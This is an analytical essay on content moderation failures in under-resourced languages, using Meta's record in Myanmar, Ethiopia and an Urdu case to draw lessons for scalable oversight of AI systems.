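# Content Moderation Failures in Under-Resourced Languages as Evidence About AI Oversight

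## How content moderation works and what scalable oversight means

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, images and videos may stay on an online service. All the large social media companies do it in broadly similar ways. Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed the rules and practices of fourteen platforms and described three connected parts: guidelines on what users may not post, ways of detecting violations, and enforcement, which ranges from warning labels to removal. To detect violations, platforms use reports from users, software that scans posts, and human moderators. Users whose posts are removed can usually appeal.

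Nearly all of this assumes that someone at the company can read the post. That assumption is safe in English but not in many other languages, and companies have run their services in those languages anyway, most notoriously in Myanmar in the 2010s. When no one at the company can read a post, it still makes decisions using indirect checks, such as a machine translation, a user's complaint or a software score. People who work on AI safety worry about a similar problem, in which AI systems produce work that the humans responsible for them cannot judge. The search for ways to supervise such systems is called scalable oversight.

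### One reported post

In January 2022, the Facebook page of an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported a Taliban spokesman's announcement that schools and colleges for girls and women would reopen in March. The post drew about 300 views. The page's administrator later took the case to the Oversight Board, which Facebook's owner, Meta, set up to review its decisions and which can overrule them. The Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes what happened to the post.

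A reader clicked "report post" and then abandoned the form. The click alone triggered a classifier, software trained to score whether content breaks a rule. It rated the post a possible violation of Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and sent it for human review. An Urdu-speaking reviewer decided that the post praised the Taliban and removed it the same day. Meta also barred the administrator from posting publicly for three days. The administrator appealed, and a second Urdu speaker agreed with the first. The post then went into another queue, meant to catch wrongful removals, but nobody opened it there. It stayed down until the Oversight Board picked the case. Meta then decided that the post was ordinary news reporting, which its rules allow, and restored it.

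This is how the process works in a language Meta supports. Urdu has about 230 million speakers, and Meta had software that could score Urdu content and reviewers who could read it. In languages with less support, each step fails in a different way.

Software first has to identify a post's language, because the choice of reviewer, and often of classifier, depends on it. This step is less reliable than most people would guess. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label web text in 109 language varieties and ran eight widely used identification tools on it. They scored the tools by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how much of a language a tool catches with how often its labels are right. Counting only the languages each tool covers, the averages ranged from 43.5 to 79.3, with half of them in the 60s. A tool scores zero on a language it doesn't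 cover, since it has no correct label to give. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had to use existing tools to find the text. On African languages in a wider pool of test data, OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 66.6, compared with 90.6 for the best specialised tool.

The mistakes also lean in one direction. In *CHALIS* (2026), researchers tested four tools on pairs of closely related European languages, and several tools labeled nearly all the ambiguous sentences as the larger language of the pair. Results from four European pairs may not apply to Arabic dialects or the languages of South India, but *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports similar problems, based on interviews with 22 AI specialists who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Tools mistook Tamil mixed with English for Kannada or Telugu mixed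 with English, and they often mistook local languages written in Latin letters for English. A mislabeled post goes to the software and reviewers for another language without triggering an error message.

The classifier comes next. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes software that finds harmful posts before users see them, decides some cases alone when a violation is highly likely, and ranks the rest for human reviewers. By late 2024, Meta was ranking that queue by how severe the potential harm was, how fast the post was spreading and how likely it was to break a rule. If the classifier cannot interpret a language, its estimates of severity and likelihood are close to guesswork, and a dangerous post can end up at the bottom of the queue. The weakness persists because Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, and a language without reviewers produces none.

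A case from Ethiopia shows how much can depend on that training. In 2021 Meta's Amharic classifier gave a post about wartime atrocities a score too low for automatic removal. According to the Oversight Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*, the post reached a human reader because Meta was sampling Amharic posts, including low-scoring ones, to improve the classifier. There is no such sampling in languages that have no classifier.

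User reports should make up for some of this, since users can read posts that the company cannot. But the company receives only a click and perhaps a category, and Meta lets software settle some reports without human review. In a Sudanese case summarised by Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024), users reported a video of a captive of the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, soon after it was posted. Meta did not prioritise the reports for human review, and it closed one user's appeal without looking at the content. Users also need to know the rules, but the Oversight Board found in the Urdu case that Meta had missed its own deadline for translating changes to the relevant policy.

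Routing means sending a post to a reviewer who knows its language or dialect. For example, a Tagalog post reported in the middle of the night in the Philippines goes to a Tagalog speaker there or in another time zone (Meta, 2022). At the time, Meta's teams reviewed content in over 50 languages. Some rules need no routing because anyone can recognise nudity. Where context matters, as with bullying, software sends the post to people with the right language expertise, who can escalate it, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Routing depends on a correct language label, and even a correct label can be too coarse. One industry practitioner told Shahid and colleagues that their company had assigned Kenyan moderators content in Swahili dialects they did not understand.

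A person then reads the post. Two Urdu speakers misjudged the newspaper's post, and Meta could not explain why, because its reviewers record which rule a post broke but not their reasons. Meta also told the Oversight Board that it removes such content by default when the user's intention is unclear. That default applies to a minority of posts when the reviewer is fluent, but to many more when the reviewer only half understands the dialect and often can't tell what the user intended.

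An appeal helps only if the second reviewer knows more than the first. If nobody on the staff reads the language, the appeal goes to another person who cannot read the post. The last queue in the Urdu case was supposed to be a safeguard, but software ranked its contents too, by factors such as predicted reach and the probability of a mistake. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on it, so a post with 300 views had little chance of being reviewed.

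### Why 80 million speakers may not be enough

An under-resourced language (many sources say "low-resource") is one with little digital text, few trained annotators and weak software support, however many people speak it. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, examined four such languages. It estimates that Maghrebi Arabic has about 100 million speakers, Swahili and Tamil about 80 million each, and Quechua about 10 million.

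These 80 million people leave so little text behind partly because the open web, where developers have gathered most of their training data, is mostly in English. Elswah and colleagues report that 63.7% of websites are in English, although only 16% of the world's people speak it. Amharic is one of the four most spoken languages in Ethiopia, yet W3Techs' *Usage of Amharic as content language* (2026) reports that less than 0.1% of the websites whose language is known use it. People write in these languages constantly, but much of that writing is on social media, where companies have restricted researchers' access. It is also often mixed with English or typed in Latin letters, which the available tools handle badly.

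The text that developers can get in many smaller languages is largely religious, as Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point out, and software that has learned a language from Bible translations is poorly suited to arguments on Facebook. Other web text is machine-translated from English and full of words no native speaker would use.

This persists for financial reasons. *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) describes a free-rider problem in which no company gains much by paying for a good public collection of Tamil or Amharic text, because any company could use it. Academic researchers have weak incentives too. Of 5,290 papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics published between May 2022 and January 2023, 311 named English in the abstract and 4,720 named no language, which almost always means English. German was the next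 most commonly named language, with 27 papers.

More text would not solve every problem. Tamil and Swahili form long words from many parts, and software designed around English often splits them in the wrong place. Shahid and colleagues give the example of a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, which software shortens to a word meaning "sprout", so the abusive message goes undetected.

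### Two directions of error

That Tamil message is a case of under-enforcement, which means leaving up content that breaks the rules. Over-enforcement means removing content that follows the rules, as happened to the Urdu newspaper. Suppose users write 100 posts in some language, and ten of them break the rules. Software removes eight posts, but only four of those broke the rules, so six bad posts stay up and four harmless ones are taken down. An overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for checking the system, sees eight removals but cannot tell how many were correct without being able to read the language.

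Platforms that don't understand a language can both remove posts they should allow and miss posts they should remove. The Oversight Board reviewed two posts about the Oromo Liberation Front, a legally registered party in Ethiopia. Meta had removed them after confusing the party with a similarly named organisation on its list of violent groups. In a survey by Elswah and colleagues of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, 41% said that a platform had removed or restricted something of theirs. Yet some Quechua speakers told the same researchers that they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because Quechua often went unmoderated. These users' accounts cannot establish an error rate, but they are consistent with a system that moderates posts without understanding much of their content.

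Users usually know when a platform has wrongly removed their post, and they may appeal. A threat that stays up generates a record only if somebody reports it and the company processes the report. A company that judged its performance by appeals would therefore learn much more about wrongful removals than about harmful posts it failed to remove.

### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise AI models reliably, even after they reach roughly human-level performance. Supervision here means labelling, rewarding or criticising a model's outputs. Scalable oversight is hard to test because if a model outperforms every human supervisor, no one can judge whether the supervision worked.

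Sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets round this by choosing a task on which the model falls between non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task and want it done properly, but lack some knowledge or skill they would need to do it or check it alone. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it as they would wish. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced the result is good, without help from experts or from reference books that experts have written. The experts, who could judge the work directly, examine it only after that. Researchers then revise the method and repeat the cycle, hoping to find one that works the first time with no expert to check it. Cotra's example was a group of people without medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical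 literature.

In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by using multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key in place of experts, and by showing participants the correct answer after each question. They acknowledged that this removed one of the main difficulties for non-experts, working out for themselves when their method has become good enough to rely on.

A social media company moderating a language its staff cannot read has no such answer key. It is in roughly the same position as the non-expert. It knows its own rules and has a classifier and a translation tool, but it cannot check either tool. Native speakers are the experts, and too often they get involved only afterward, as journalists, researchers or investigators who establish what the company missed. Moderation is therefore a real case of an overseer relying on indirect checks, where mistakes can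 do harm that no laboratory would permit. It can help show how much such an overseer misses and whether the overseer can find out before the harm is done, which matters well beyond social media.

The analogy is imperfect because a company can hire native speakers if it is willing to pay them, whereas there would be no experts to hire for the AI systems that most concern oversight researchers. Native speakers also don't settle every case. Two Amharic-speaking moderators removed the Raya Kobo post as hate speech, and Meta then called the removal a mistake. The Oversight Board obtained two more translations and concluded that the post should come down under a different rule. The translations agreed on the main point, that the post accused Tigrayan civilians of helping to commit atrocities, and the dispute was over what the rules required.

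The two problems have recently begun to merge. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that Meta would cut back on contract moderators and rely on systems built on large language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says these systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but gives no accuracy figures for any of them. People still make the most consequential decisions. Before a system goes live, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible test where such reviewers exist, but it is hard to see what Meta would use for comparison in a language that never had any.

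The evidence comes in several kinds, which do not deserve equal weight. A case report can establish that a particular post stayed up and what followed, but not how many other posts stayed up. Company records cover far more posts, though they include only what the company chose to count and publish. Outsiders who submit test posts know the right decision for each one, but their samples are small. Staffing figures and interviews describe a company's capacity to read posts more than the mistakes it makes. Controlled experiments on AI models and human judges are best at isolating causes, although the tasks differ somewhat from moderation on a live platform.

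## Myanmar: case reports from 2013 to 2018

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The country is largely Buddhist and denies most of them citizenship. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police stations, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in Rakhine, and some 700,000 people fled the country. For years before that, people had used Facebook to call for violence against the Rohingya and other Muslims. They wrote mostly in Burmese, the country's main language, and Facebook (the company, renamed Meta in 2021) employed almost nobody who could read it.

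Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) is the fullest account of how this happened. Reuters interviewed former content reviewers, read messages from Facebook employees to activists, and worked with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, to collect hateful posts that were still online.

Facebook spread through Myanmar very fast, while the company's ability to read what users there wrote grew much more slowly. In 2012 only 1.1% of the population used the internet. The government opened the phone market to foreign companies in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, and many people used no website except Facebook.

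### From one Burmese reader to ninety-nine

In 2014 Facebook had a single reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015, and the total reached about four that year, split between Dublin and Manila, where the consulting firm Accenture reviewed content for Facebook. Accenture later moved the operation to Kuala Lumpur, partly because it expected to recruit Burmese speakers more easily there. By June 2018 about 60 people at Accenture were reviewing posts from Myanmar. *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*, an article by Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon in the magazine Frontier Myanmar, reports a Facebook spokesperson's figure of 99 reviewers in November 2018.

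| Date | Reviewers for Burmese | Active users | Users per reviewer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | not given | – | Reuters |
| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | about 1,825,000 | Reuters |
| June 2018 | about 60, at Accenture only | 18 million | about 300,000 | Reuters |
| November 2018 | 99 | 20 million | about 202,000 | Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon |

These figures are approximate. A former employee told Reuters that Facebook had three more Burmese speakers of its own in Dublin in April 2018. Counting them would lower the June ratio to about 286,000. When Reuters asked how many Burmese speakers Facebook had worldwide, an official said that it was "impossible to know" definitively, and that there were not enough.

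Even the best of these ratios was worse than Facebook's global average. Victoire Rio, who led the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network, told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon that the average was one reviewer for every 115,000 users. Myanmar would have needed about 174 reviewers to match it. Roose and Mozur (2018), in *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here's His Apology*, reported a higher estimate from Jes Kaliebe Petersen, the head of Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon. Facebook had hired about 1,200 moderators in Germany, where the law requires close attention to hate speech, and Petersen calculated that Myanmar would need about 800 to have the same ratio.

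Facebook could easily have paid for 800 reviewers who read Burmese. Reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned roughly $850 to $1,000 a month, so their wages would have cost at most $9.6 million a year, or about 0.06% of Facebook's 2017 net income of $15.9 billion. Offices and managers would have cost more, and finding 800 suitable people might have taken some time. Still, Facebook couldn't review Burmese posts mainly because it had not hired people who read the language.

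A ratio is also a poor measure of how well reviewers understand what they read. Myanmar has more than 100 languages, and local technology groups doubted Facebook's assurance that it could review the others as well as Burmese. Rio pointed out that reviewers in Dublin needed permission to work in Ireland, so many came from the diaspora and had not lived in Myanmar since most of the country came online. They could read Burmese, but they may not have known what new slang meant or why a particular rumour was dangerous.

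A ratio also doesn't show which posts the reviewers saw. Former reviewers told Reuters that they had often judged 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, though Facebook said it set no quota. At that pace, four people could review about 4,000 items a day. They worked through a queue made up mostly of posts that users had reported and did not search for hate speech themselves, so they did not see posts that never entered the queue.

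### What Facebook used in place of reading

User reports were supposed to fill that queue. In the early years, people in Myanmar could post in Burmese, but Facebook's interface, including the menus for reporting a post, was in English, which most people in the country do not speak. Someone who recognized a threat therefore had to explain it through a multi-step form they might not understand. Facebook later introduced a Burmese interface with the help of volunteer translators.

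Activists who knew English had trouble too. One reported a photo of an aid worker in Rakhine, posted with a comment calling him a traitor to the nation. Users had shared it 229 times. Facebook replied that it had reviewed the photo and found no violation of its rules. After activists had complained for six weeks, an employee explained that the report covered the photo but not the comment above it, which was what endangered him. Facebook's answer was correct about the photo, and an overseer who counted closed reports would have counted this one as handled.

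Before Accenture hired its first Burmese speakers, the people in Manila who reviewed content from Myanmar spoke English. One of them told Reuters that when they came across possible hate speech they could not read, "we would say, 'I don't know the language.'" Facebook then had to solve the problem, and at that point it had one Burmese speaker in Dublin. This was a relatively good way to fail, because the reviewer knew they could not read the post and passed it on. The company got a clear signal that it lacked Burmese readers, but for a long time it did little about it.

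Former reviewers also said they were trained to err on the side of leaving content up. Under that default, a post stays online when nobody is sure what it means. In the Urdu newspaper's case, years later, the default was to remove such posts.

Software also had difficulty with Burmese, starting with fonts. Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode is the international standard that assigns a number to each character. Many people in Myanmar instead used Zawgyi, a local font that assigns some of the same numbers to different characters. Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon explain that Unicode allows only one way to type a Burmese word, while Zawgyi allows several. Two versions of a slur may look the same to a reader with the right font but be stored as different strings, so a program that matches stored text would not match one to the other. A Facebook official acknowledged to Reuters that the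 way fonts displayed Burmese made it hard for the company's systems to interpret the script and identify slurs. By late 2018, Facebook had stopped offering Zawgyi as a setting for new users.

According to Facebook's own figures, its software found only 13% of the hate speech the company removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, soon after the army's campaign began. Users reported the rest. The software's share, called the proactive rate, rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. The software probably did improve, but the rate leaves out every post that neither software nor users caught.

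Machine translation produced the best-known example from Myanmar. A Burmese post from August 2017 used a slur for Muslims and urged readers to kill all those they saw in the country and leave none alive. Facebook's translation tool translated this as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

The mistranslation shows what an English-speaking employee would have learned from checking the post with Facebook's own tool. The translation is odd but grammatical and harmless. An error message or a string of nonsense would have led the employee to look for a Burmese speaker, but a sentence about a rainbow gives them little reason to do so. This makes it a worse failure than that of the reviewer in Manila who admitted to not knowing the language. The mistranslation does not prove that the detection software misread the post, because Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate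 speech. One example also cannot give an error rate.

Crude automation caused the opposite problem, the removal of legitimate posts. In 2017 Facebook's software removed every mention of the word "kalar", in Burmese and in English. The word was originally a neutral term for foreigners but can also be a slur against people of South Asian descent, and the software could not distinguish between the two uses. In October 2018 Facebook took down the Myanmar Pressphoto Agency's page for nearly ten hours after it posted news photographs of a rally with Wirathu, a nationalist monk notorious for his anti-Muslim speeches. The agency's founder guessed that software had reacted to pictures of the monk and the army's commander. Rio told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon that moderation errors had visibly increased in the third quarter of 2018, the same quarter in which the proactive rate reached its new high.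 Facebook may have been catching more hate speech while also making more mistakes, but its published percentage did not measure mistakes.

The strongest evidence of under-enforcement is the material that reporters found on Facebook themselves. In August 2018 Reuters counted more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos still on the site that attacked the Rohingya or other Muslims. Almost all were in Burmese, and some had been up for as long as six years. In one, from December 2013, a user responded to a restaurant advertisement for Rohingya-style food by recommending Hitler's treatment of the Jews as a model. Reuters sent some of this material to Facebook, which removed it and said that all of it broke its rules.

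Once someone at Facebook knew what these posts said, nobody disagreed about what the rules required, so the problem was finding and reading them. In the Urdu and Raya Kobo cases, by contrast, people who had read the posts still disagreed about what the rules required. The collection can't show what share of hateful posts Facebook missed, because the reporters were searching for hate speech and Facebook published no data on hate speech in Myanmar that would have let them work out a rate.

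### Warnings that came in English

Much of what Facebook needed to know about Myanmar reached it in English. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian documentary filmmaker studying at Stanford University, went to the company's headquarters to warn Elliott Schrage, its vice president of communications and public policy, about hate speech in Myanmar. Schrage put Callan in touch with internet.org, a Facebook project to bring the internet to developing countries, and with two Facebook officials. Callan told Reuters that none of these contacts could deal with the actual problem.

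Between March and December 2014, Matt Schissler, an American doctoral student, held calls and online discussions with Facebook officials about hate speech and false rumours. Schissler and other activists sent examples, including a Burmese page whose name promised genocide against Muslims. Facebook removed the page. Company employees and activists also discussed such problems in a private Facebook group, where employees disclosed how few Burmese-speaking reviewers the company had.

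In July 2014, riots broke out in Mandalay and two men died after a false rumour spread on Facebook and elsewhere that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman. Myanmar's government asked Chris Tun, a Deloitte consultant, to contact Facebook. He made no progress at first, and the government briefly blocked the site. Facebook eventually agreed to let officials report false stories by email and to take down pages once it had verified the complaints. Tun soon found that the company could not handle Burmese text. "We had to translate it into English for them," he told Reuters.

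This arrangement was risky even if every translation was honest, because Facebook relied on a government to tell it what its own citizens were saying and had very little means of checking the translations. UN investigators later established that, three years after this, the country's military was itself running a network of hateful Facebook pages.

The warnings continued in 2015. Schissler gave a talk to more than a dozen employees at Facebook's headquarters in March. In May David Madden, the founder of Phandeeyar, gave another talk there and showed a doctored picture, which had spread on Facebook, of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's Buddhist de facto leader, in a Muslim headscarf. Madden's group was in contact with the company dozens of times over the following years. According to Madden, Mia Garlick, Facebook's director of Asia Pacific policy, was at the May talk. In a 2018 statement to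 Reuters, she conceded that the company had been "too slow" to act on what activists, academics and others in the country had told it.

Neglect seems to explain Facebook's staffing failure better than the language barrier does. Facebook didn't need to understand Burmese to know that it should hire people who could read it when millions of its users spoke it. But the barrier probably made neglect easier. Activists could give Facebook one page or photograph at a time, and without Burmese readers the company had no good way to find out whether each was a rare case or one of thousands. It could remove the page Schissler had reported without knowing how much similar material remained.

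An incident in September 2017, during the army's campaign, shows how Facebook came to depend on volunteers. Chain messages spread across Myanmar on Facebook Messenger, warning both Buddhists and Muslims to prepare for a confrontation on 11 September. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Vox that the company's systems had detected and stopped the incendiary messages. Six Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) replied in an open letter that they believed they had been the "system" in this case.

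According to the groups, the messages had been circulating for three days when they found them and emailed Facebook on 9 September. Word reached Zuckerberg more than four days after circulation began. Messenger had no way to report a message, at least in Myanmar. The groups knew of no Burmese-speaking staff at Facebook whom they could approach directly, and they credited their success to a confident English speaker with contacts among senior people at the company. Meanwhile, the messages had caused widespread fear and at least three violent incidents, though no bloodshed.

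The groups had another complaint. Someone was deliberately sending the messages to large numbers of strangers, so recipients often did not know the sender. Facebook could in principle have noticed this pattern from its own data, whatever language the messages were in, but apparently it did not.

Zuckerberg apologised by email for not having been clear enough about the groups' role. He wrote that he had meant to highlight the artificial intelligence Facebook was building to find abusive content before users reported it, and that the company had added dozens more Burmese-language reviewers. Roose and Mozur published the exchange. The groups wrote back to ask how many Burmese-speaking reviewers there were, how many accounts Facebook had removed and how long it took on average to respond to a report. Four months later an official declined to tell Reuters how many Burmese-speaking reviewers there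 were.

Intentionally or not, Zuckerberg described an email from volunteers as a success for Facebook's detection systems. Anyone who relied on his description would have trusted those systems more because of an incident in which they had failed.

### What UN investigators found

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar was the first of two UN bodies to report on Facebook's part in the violence. Its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told journalists in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). News stories have repeated the phrase since, but Darusman explained it in milder terms, saying that social media had "substantively contributed" to the level of acrimony, dissension and conflict among the public.

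The mission documented more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or the Rohingya, and said the messages it cited were a small sample. Its August 2018 report, quoted in The Western Journal, called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" but said it had improved in recent months. Facebook then announced that it was banning 20 Myanmar individuals and organisations from its platform, and removed 18 Facebook accounts, one Instagram account and 52 pages.

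The second body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), collects evidence for use in court. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines content that appeared between July and December 2017 on 43 pages that Facebook removed in August 2018. Investigators found 10,485 items of hate speech, according to The Jakarta Post (2024). The pages formed a single network with clear ties to the Myanmar military, which was therefore spreading hatred of the Rohingya while its soldiers were attacking them.

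The 10,485 items averaged about 57 a day over the six months. One Burmese-speaking reviewer working at the pace that Facebook's former reviewers described could have read each day's items in a morning. The reviewer would first have had to know which pages to look at, and those pages also carried other material. But for this network at least, the volume of hateful posts would not have overwhelmed even a very small team.

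Some of the clues did not require Burmese either. The IIMM investigators linked the pages through shared creators, administrators and editors, posts from the same internet addresses, and identical material that appeared on several pages within minutes. Facebook had removed 37 of the 43 pages for misrepresenting who was behind them and for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and only six because it considered that they had engaged in human rights violations. An overseer who can't read a language can still usefully watch for accounts that act together. But Facebook took the pages down a year after the killings began, and this method would not catch ordinary users who spread hatred on their own.

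The investigators chose pages that Facebook had already removed, so the count of 10,485 doesn't measure how common hate speech was on the rest of the site. It also doesn't show whether users had reported any of these posts in 2017, or whether a reviewer had looked at them and left them up.

### How much violence better reading could have prevented

Case reports are good at showing how a check fails. We can follow the photograph of the aid worker from the report to the wrong answer to the eventual removal, and see what the people involved did not know at each step. But we can't tell from these reports how many people would have lived if Facebook had employed 800 Burmese speakers. To estimate that, we would need to know what would have happened in that case, or at least compare similar places where people saw different amounts of hate speech. None of these reports contains such a comparison.

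There is some reason to doubt that the effect would have been large. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, clashes between Buddhists and Rohingya in Rakhine killed scores of people and displaced 140,000. The army committed the worst violence of 2017, and removing posts would not have taken away its weapons. Generals willing to run a secret network of Facebook pages would presumably have found other ways to spread the same material.

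However, faster removal could plausibly have helped when ordinary people, rather than the army, acted on something false they had just read. The Mandalay riots followed a rumour that spread partly on Facebook, and the chain messages of September 2017 led to three violent incidents within days. Faster removal might also have weakened public support for the army's campaign, although nobody has measured that.

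The fact-finding mission wrote that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to real-world discrimination and violence still had to be "independently and thoroughly examined". In a review that Facebook commissioned, the consultancy BSR accepted in November 2018 that posts had been linked to violence but found that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood", as quoted by TechYes (2018). I would not put much weight on any estimate of lives that better moderation would have saved in Myanmar. Even a reliable estimate would have to separate the effect of Facebook's failure to remove posts from the effect of its ranking software promoting them, a rival explanation that is more prominent in the Ethiopian cases.

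### Where the court cases stand

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. It was the first time the court had found a state responsible for committing genocide, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The judges found that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya.

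The Gambia, which brought the case, had used the IIMM's analysis to argue that the military deliberately spread hate speech on social media, particularly Facebook, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts. The IIMM had shared nine analytical reports, including the Facebook study, and its *ICJ* page on the case says the judges gave considerable weight to six of them but does not specify which six.

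The defendant was Myanmar, so the judgment does not settle what Meta owes anyone. In *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026), a statement from the day before the ruling, the Myanmar Internet Project was still asking platforms for stronger moderation in Myanmar's languages. Human Rights Myanmar had found in tests up to July 2026 that Facebook often left hateful posts up after they were reported.

Rohingya refugees have so far had no success against Facebook in American courts. In 2021 two women, suing anonymously on behalf of a larger group, asked for at least $150 billion. They argued that Facebook's design had encouraged and amplified hatred, and that the company had too few competent moderators and gave users no way to report posts in Burmese. A district court dismissed the suit because the women had missed a two-year filing deadline.

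In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Its decision, *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, rests on Section 230, part of a 1996 American law that shields online services from liability as publishers of what their users post. The judges held that recommending posts to users is something a publisher does, and that a complaint about too little moderation concerns the core of what the law protects. In a commentary on the ruling, *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman notes that the plaintiffs mentioned English-only reporting once in their opening brief and did not develop the point, so the court treated the language argument as forfeited.

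At this stage of a lawsuit, judges assume that the plaintiffs' plausible allegations are true and ask whether the law would allow the claim, so the opinion is not evidence of how Facebook operated in Myanmar. Because the suit failed before trial, no court has tested the allegations against the company's internal records, which might show how many reports from Myanmar went unread.

All three appeals judges wrote that their court should reconsider how broadly it reads Section 230, and the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before a larger panel. Meta opposed the request in June 2026, arguing that the court need not revisit its interpretation, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. Even if the plaintiffs win on Section 230, they will still have to overturn the district court's finding that they sued too late.

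## Ethiopia: case reports, court cases and the dispute over cause

In November 2020 a power struggle between Ethiopia's federal government and the leaders of Tigray, a northern region, became a civil war. The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the region's ruling party, fought the federal army and forces from neighbouring Amhara, which had a long-running territorial dispute with Tigray. The federal government and the TPLF signed a peace deal in November 2022. Crisis Group's *What Facebook Does (and Doesn't) Have to Do with Ethiopia's Ethnic Violence* (2023) estimates that hundreds of thousands of Ethiopians had died in sectarian violence over the preceding few years, most of them because of the war.

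Facebook had about seven million users in Ethiopia, where much of what had gone wrong in Myanmar went wrong again. The company hired readers late, outsiders warned it in English, and people who reported dangerous posts could wait weeks for an answer. The main difference is that Facebook knew about the problem this time, since its staff had ranked Ethiopia as a high-risk country and had written down how little they could see there. The cause is also disputed more sharply in Ethiopia's case, because some of the company's leading critics think its ranking software did more harm than its lack of readers.

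### What Facebook's staff had written down

Most of this evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. They show that in 2020 Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, the two most widely used languages in Ethiopia. They also show that many people who started a report never finished it, so user reports could not make up for the missing classifiers. One team called itself "blind to the extent of the problem."

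With no classifier and few completed reports, Facebook employees could not tell whether Ethiopia had a little hate speech or a lot. The company's worldwide figures would not have helped them. According to Crisis Group, Facebook's software was finding 97% of the hate speech the company removed, but a language in which it removes almost nothing barely affects this proactive rate.

The company sorted countries into tiers by their potential for violence to decide which ones needed attention. When a country crossed a threshold, the company set up a temporary response team, which might last a few months. Crisis Group writes that Ethiopia already ranked high in early 2020, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia* dates Ethiopia's designation as an "at risk country" to 2021, after the war had begun. The two may be describing different lists. An internal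 document from 2020, which the human rights organisation Amnesty International reviewed, warned that "current mitigation strategies are not enough" to stop harmful content from spreading in Ethiopia.

Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to keep in regular contact with Ethiopian civil society and to set up fast channels for reporting dangerous posts (Gathimba 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). In 2020 an assassin killed Hachalu Hundessa, a popular singer who had spoken up for the Oromo, and at least 150 people died in the riots that followed. Calls for violence had spread on Facebook almost immediately after the killing. The company translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo only after these riots, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Until then, it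 had expected users to report violations of rules that many of them could not read.

Haugen said Facebook usually added languages to its moderation program in a crisis, although even a minimal system could take up to a year to build. Facebook began work on detecting harmful posts in Amharic and Oromo at the end of 2020, about fifteen years after it started operating in Ethiopia. If a minimal system took the full year, it would have been ready at the end of 2021, when the war was a year old.

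### Meta's account of what it added

Meta says it has invested heavily in teams and technology to find and remove hate speech. It told Crisis Group that it employs staff with local expertise who focus on Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya (the main language of Tigray), and that it takes advice from civil society groups in Ethiopia. It also told the Oversight Board that it had improved its software, hired moderators and added classifiers for Ethiopian languages.

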